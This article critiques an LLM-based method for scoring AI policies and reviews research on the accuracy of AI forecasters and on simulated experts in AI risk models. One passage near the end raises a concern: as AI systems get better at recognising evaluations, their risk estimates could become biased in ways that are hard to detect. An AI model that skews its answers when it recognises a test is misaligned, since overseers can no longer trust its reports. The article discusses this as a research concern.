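1. OpenAI's o3-mini model receives a story and a list of measures, with instructions to rewrite the story as if legislation had enacted them.
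2. The same model rates the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity, magnitude (how many people the harm affects) and plausibility.
3. The researchers calculate the fall in harm as 0.65 times the drop in severity plus 0.35 times the drop in magnitude, and average it over the three stories. They use plausibility only to throw out unbelievable stories.

The first step matters most because it determines what the policy does. The process uses no data on how similar laws have worked, so a law's effect is whatever o3-mini writes. The instructions also forbid the model to resolve the harm in the story, which is odd in a test of policies meant to reduce that harm. In one rewritten story, eight measures are in force, but the pesticide article still circulates with a label and the labourer still finds such stories tempting. In another, laws that limit AI in journalism make a newspaper warmer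 and more human, but the reporter who lost her job to AI is still out of work. A reader might well find this version less severe anyway, because its tone is gentler.

For the ratings, the researchers had o3-mini imagine a panel of five judges: a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen with children, a media manager, a foresight analyst and a professor of communication. All 15 scores come from a single response, so the five judges' opinions are not independent. The panel mainly gave the researchers more scores to choose from. They could combine one judge's severity score with another's magnitude score and keep the combination that best matched human ratings.

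They also instructed the judges to count labels that people ignore as weak protection. This is sensible, but it gave the judges an opinion about one of the policies being tested.

### What agreement with people shows

To check the model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues recruited 109 Americans, who each rated six of 18 stories. The model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be perfect. These figures are rough because there were only 18 stories. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.52 to 0.92 for severity and 0.21 to 0.84 for plausibility.

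The people agreed with one another much less. In a larger set of 234 stories with six or seven raters each, the average agreement score was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means none. A model can still match the average of such ratings, because individual quirks cancel out in a large enough group. If 0.07 is the typical correlation between two people's ratings, the averages of two separate groups of 36, roughly the number who rated each of the 18 stories, would have a correlation of

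(36 × 0.07) / (1 + 35 × 0.07) = 0.73.

For groups of six or seven, it would be only about 0.33. The model therefore estimates how alarming the average American finds a story, but provides little information about any particular person's reaction.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the policy would work. If people and the model all predicted that labels on AI-written articles would calm a divided town, their ratings could correlate perfectly even if real readers ignored the labels. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. The model both predicts a law's consequences and rates the resulting story, but the researchers could check only the ratings against people.

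Even that check is indirect, because the correlations are for scores of whole stories, while the method depends on the change in score between two versions of a story. A rater could reliably tell alarming stories from mild ones but still misjudge how much a law had improved one of them. The researchers also compared o3-mini with two Claude models, which gave lower scores overall but showed no significant difference in the size of the drops. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one model, though all three could still be wrong in the same way about what the laws would do.

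### Which policies came out as helpful

The final score for a combination of measures is

α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support,

after rescaling so that the three parts are comparable. The four authors rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3, or as not viable. Public support came from people who had rated how far they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it was. The weights α, β and γ are for the user to choose.

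The 31 measures against manipulation can form more than two billion combinations, far too many to test. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations (about 200 here), scores them, mixes parts of the best ones to make new combinations, and repeats until the scores stop improving. One run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

| Weights | Average number of measures | Drop in severity | Drop in magnitude |
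|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Half on harm reduction, a quarter each on cost and support | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm reduction and cost, ignoring support | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm reduction and support, ignoring cost | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |

The most common measure against manipulation was making technology companies be open about how they collect and use data, which appeared in 69% of the winning combinations. Fact-checking all content and rejecting sensational stories appeared in 63% of the winning combinations against sensational news. The leading measures against unemployment were for publishers not to replace journalists with AI and to strengthen the human element in their work. When the researchers ignored cost, two-thirds of the winning combinations included at least one measure that an expert had ruled out as illegal or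 technically impossible.

The list is short under equal weights partly because the formula adds up costs but averages public support. The data-transparency measure has a cost of 2 and a support score of 19.74. Adding the next most popular measure, openness about AI in news stories, raises the cost to 3 and lowers average support to 19.32. A second measure therefore has to reduce harm considerably to keep the overall score from falling.

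The cost ratings are also misleading because they count only the burden on the party named as taking the measure. Having publishers fact-check every story is rated 3, but having the government require publishers and technology companies to check facts is rated 1, because passing a rule places little burden on a government. A policymaker who relied on these scores would prefer the mandate, even though publishers would still have to do the checking.

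One or two measures achieve nearly three-quarters of the drop in severity that eleven do, which is also suspicious. The first measure may account for most of the drop, or almost any rewriting may make a story milder. Rewriting the stories with an irrelevant law, such as one on parking fines, would help to distinguish these explanations. The search also favours combinations that score well by chance, since o3-mini may happen to write milder stories for some than for others. Two-thirds of the winning combinations appeared only once, so policymakers should pay more attention to measures that recur across winning combinations than to any single winner.

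### How accurate AI forecasters are

A simulation of 2029 can't yet be checked against events, but AI systems have also answered thousands of ordinary forecasting questions, and they have improved quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and found the best of them still well behind expert forecasters. The later results below come from Metaculus (2026), the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* and *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters.

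| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ForecastBench | Best model's Brier score 0.101, superforecasters' 0.081 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus questions on science, health, geopolitics and AI | Pro Forecasters ahead; Metaculus projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027 |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench | Best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| 5 September 2026 | Summer Metaculus Cup | AI systems first, second and fifth; people third and fourth |

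ForecastBench's dataset questions are generated by a program and are about figures such as share prices or economic statistics. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and more often concern one-off events. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. Across both kinds of question, the test comparing it with superforecasters found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.41), though there may still be one.

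The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' answers. It has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with human results from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

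A second weakness, which matters more for policy, is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August clearly beat this price once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore score very well by staying near the price, but a question about a licensing law that nobody has proposed yet usually has no price to copy.

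The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of an old baseline because people and AI systems competed on the same questions over the same summer. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, the questions included whether any US state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been on a particular ship, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost.

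One tournament is still weak evidence of skill. Lu cites a calculation in which the less accurate of two forecasters wins a 50-question tournament 24% of the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. It adds that the best human forecasters already use AI for research, so AI may have contributed to the human entries too.

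Together, the results suggest that AI forecasters are not much worse than good human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. The Pro Forecasters were still ahead in Metaculus's February comparison, so the results don't show that AI has overtaken them.

### Tests on conditional and policy questions

The Cup's data-centre question was about whether governments would adopt a restriction, not what effects it would have. The evidence on conditional questions is much less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. This was apparently because the systems didn't fully understand what a condition was. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind top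 superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

AI could in principle help with selection bias by affordably making a separate forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no circumstances. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company is already trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Someone would still have to choose the circumstances, and a system that handles conditions incorrectly could repeat the same error in every forecast.

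The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test forecasts of a decision's effect. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect. They can then check whether an AI system that forecasts the game well also forecasts the effects of changing a decision well. Real politics is harder to forecast than Freeciv, so a system that failed in the game would be a poor guide to the effects of an arms control treaty.

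*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a small test on five real policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. Language models and 12 people familiar with the system had to say whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same in two periods after each change, making 40 questions. The researchers determined the correct answers by comparing actual activity with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the change. Questions about a policy's effects are much closer to what a policymaker needs than ordinary forecasting questions. But the answers counted as correct depend on that estimate, and 40 questions about five changes on one platform can't show whether models or people would be better at judging the effects of a national law.

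Randomised experiments provide firmer answers. Barnett and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes predicted the results of social science experiments better than human forecasters did. That is encouraging for policies that resemble these experiments, such as a new warning label, but less relevant to chip controls or a treaty.

Forecasting AI policy is harder still because AI systems, like human superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts whether one could simply tell a system to assume fast progress. They said this doesn't work, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. This is a serious problem for policy questions, which often start from that assumption.

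### Simulated experts in risk estimates

Some researchers who model AI risks already use language models in place of specialists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses the practice. A risk model breaks a danger such as an AI-assisted cyberattack into steps and needs a probability for each. A risk model with 15 steps and four levels of AI ability would need 60 estimates, which would take each specialist 20 hours at 20 minutes per estimate.

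Workshop participants said that useful estimates require people who know both a field, such as cybersecurity, and what AI can do in it, and that such people are rare. Experts simulated by language models are cheap and always available. Jackson and colleagues also mention promising research in which simulated experts' estimates were highly correlated with those of human experts or with known answers. Some participants worried about the lack of evidence that the method works, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether it does.

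The low cost makes it tempting to ask a hundred simulated experts, but this helps only if their errors differ. Their answers depend heavily on training data, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Suppose each simulated expert is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors were independent, the average of 100 would typically be wrong by 1 point. If the correlation between any two errors were 0.8, it would be

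10 × √(0.8 + 0.2 / 100) = 9.0 points.

The hundred answers would also be fairly close together, so the group would look confident. Human experts share sources and assumptions too, but workshop organizers can at least invite people with different training.

Answers also depend on how researchers ask. When Lu had OpenAI's o3 model write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss an event, its Brier score was 0.199, worse than the 0.135 it got when asked directly for a probability with the same news articles. That result should worry anyone who uses fiction to judge policies. Jackson and colleagues report that giving a model an expert's persona has improved estimates in other research, but this also shows that the estimates depend on wording.

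In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that single forecasts by language models were unstable and tended to be too close to 50%, for instance 60% when the right answer was 85%. They improved accuracy by combining several runs and pushing the results back towards 0% or 100%. Even a slight bias towards 50% can greatly inflate the estimated risk of a rare disaster. A bias that turned 85% into 80% would turn a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3% into about 0.95% if it shrank the log odds by the same proportion. Researchers can measure the bias on everyday questions and correct for it, but they can't check whether the same correction is right for an event that almost never happens.

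Sensitivity to wording also makes the estimates easy to manipulate. A developer that wanted to release a model could try thirty prompts on several systems and publish the lowest risk estimate. Publishing the prompts and the choice of systems before anyone sees the answers would make this harder. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. As these systems get better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

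Officials may also distrust a machine's estimate even when it is as good as a person's. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two, with simulated experts following the same structured process as human experts and people overseeing the result. Companies are already using AI forecasting, although the research is unsettled. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic provides a large American firm with scenarios of how regulation in its sector might develop, and has worked for the British government.

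Researchers could test how far to trust simulated experts by having them forecast the results of studies that are already planned. For example, AI systems and a human panel could both predict the results of the next laboratory trial of how much language models help beginners. Because the trial would assign participants at random, its results would show which group had better judged the effect of an intervention. Few forecasting tests so far have measured this.
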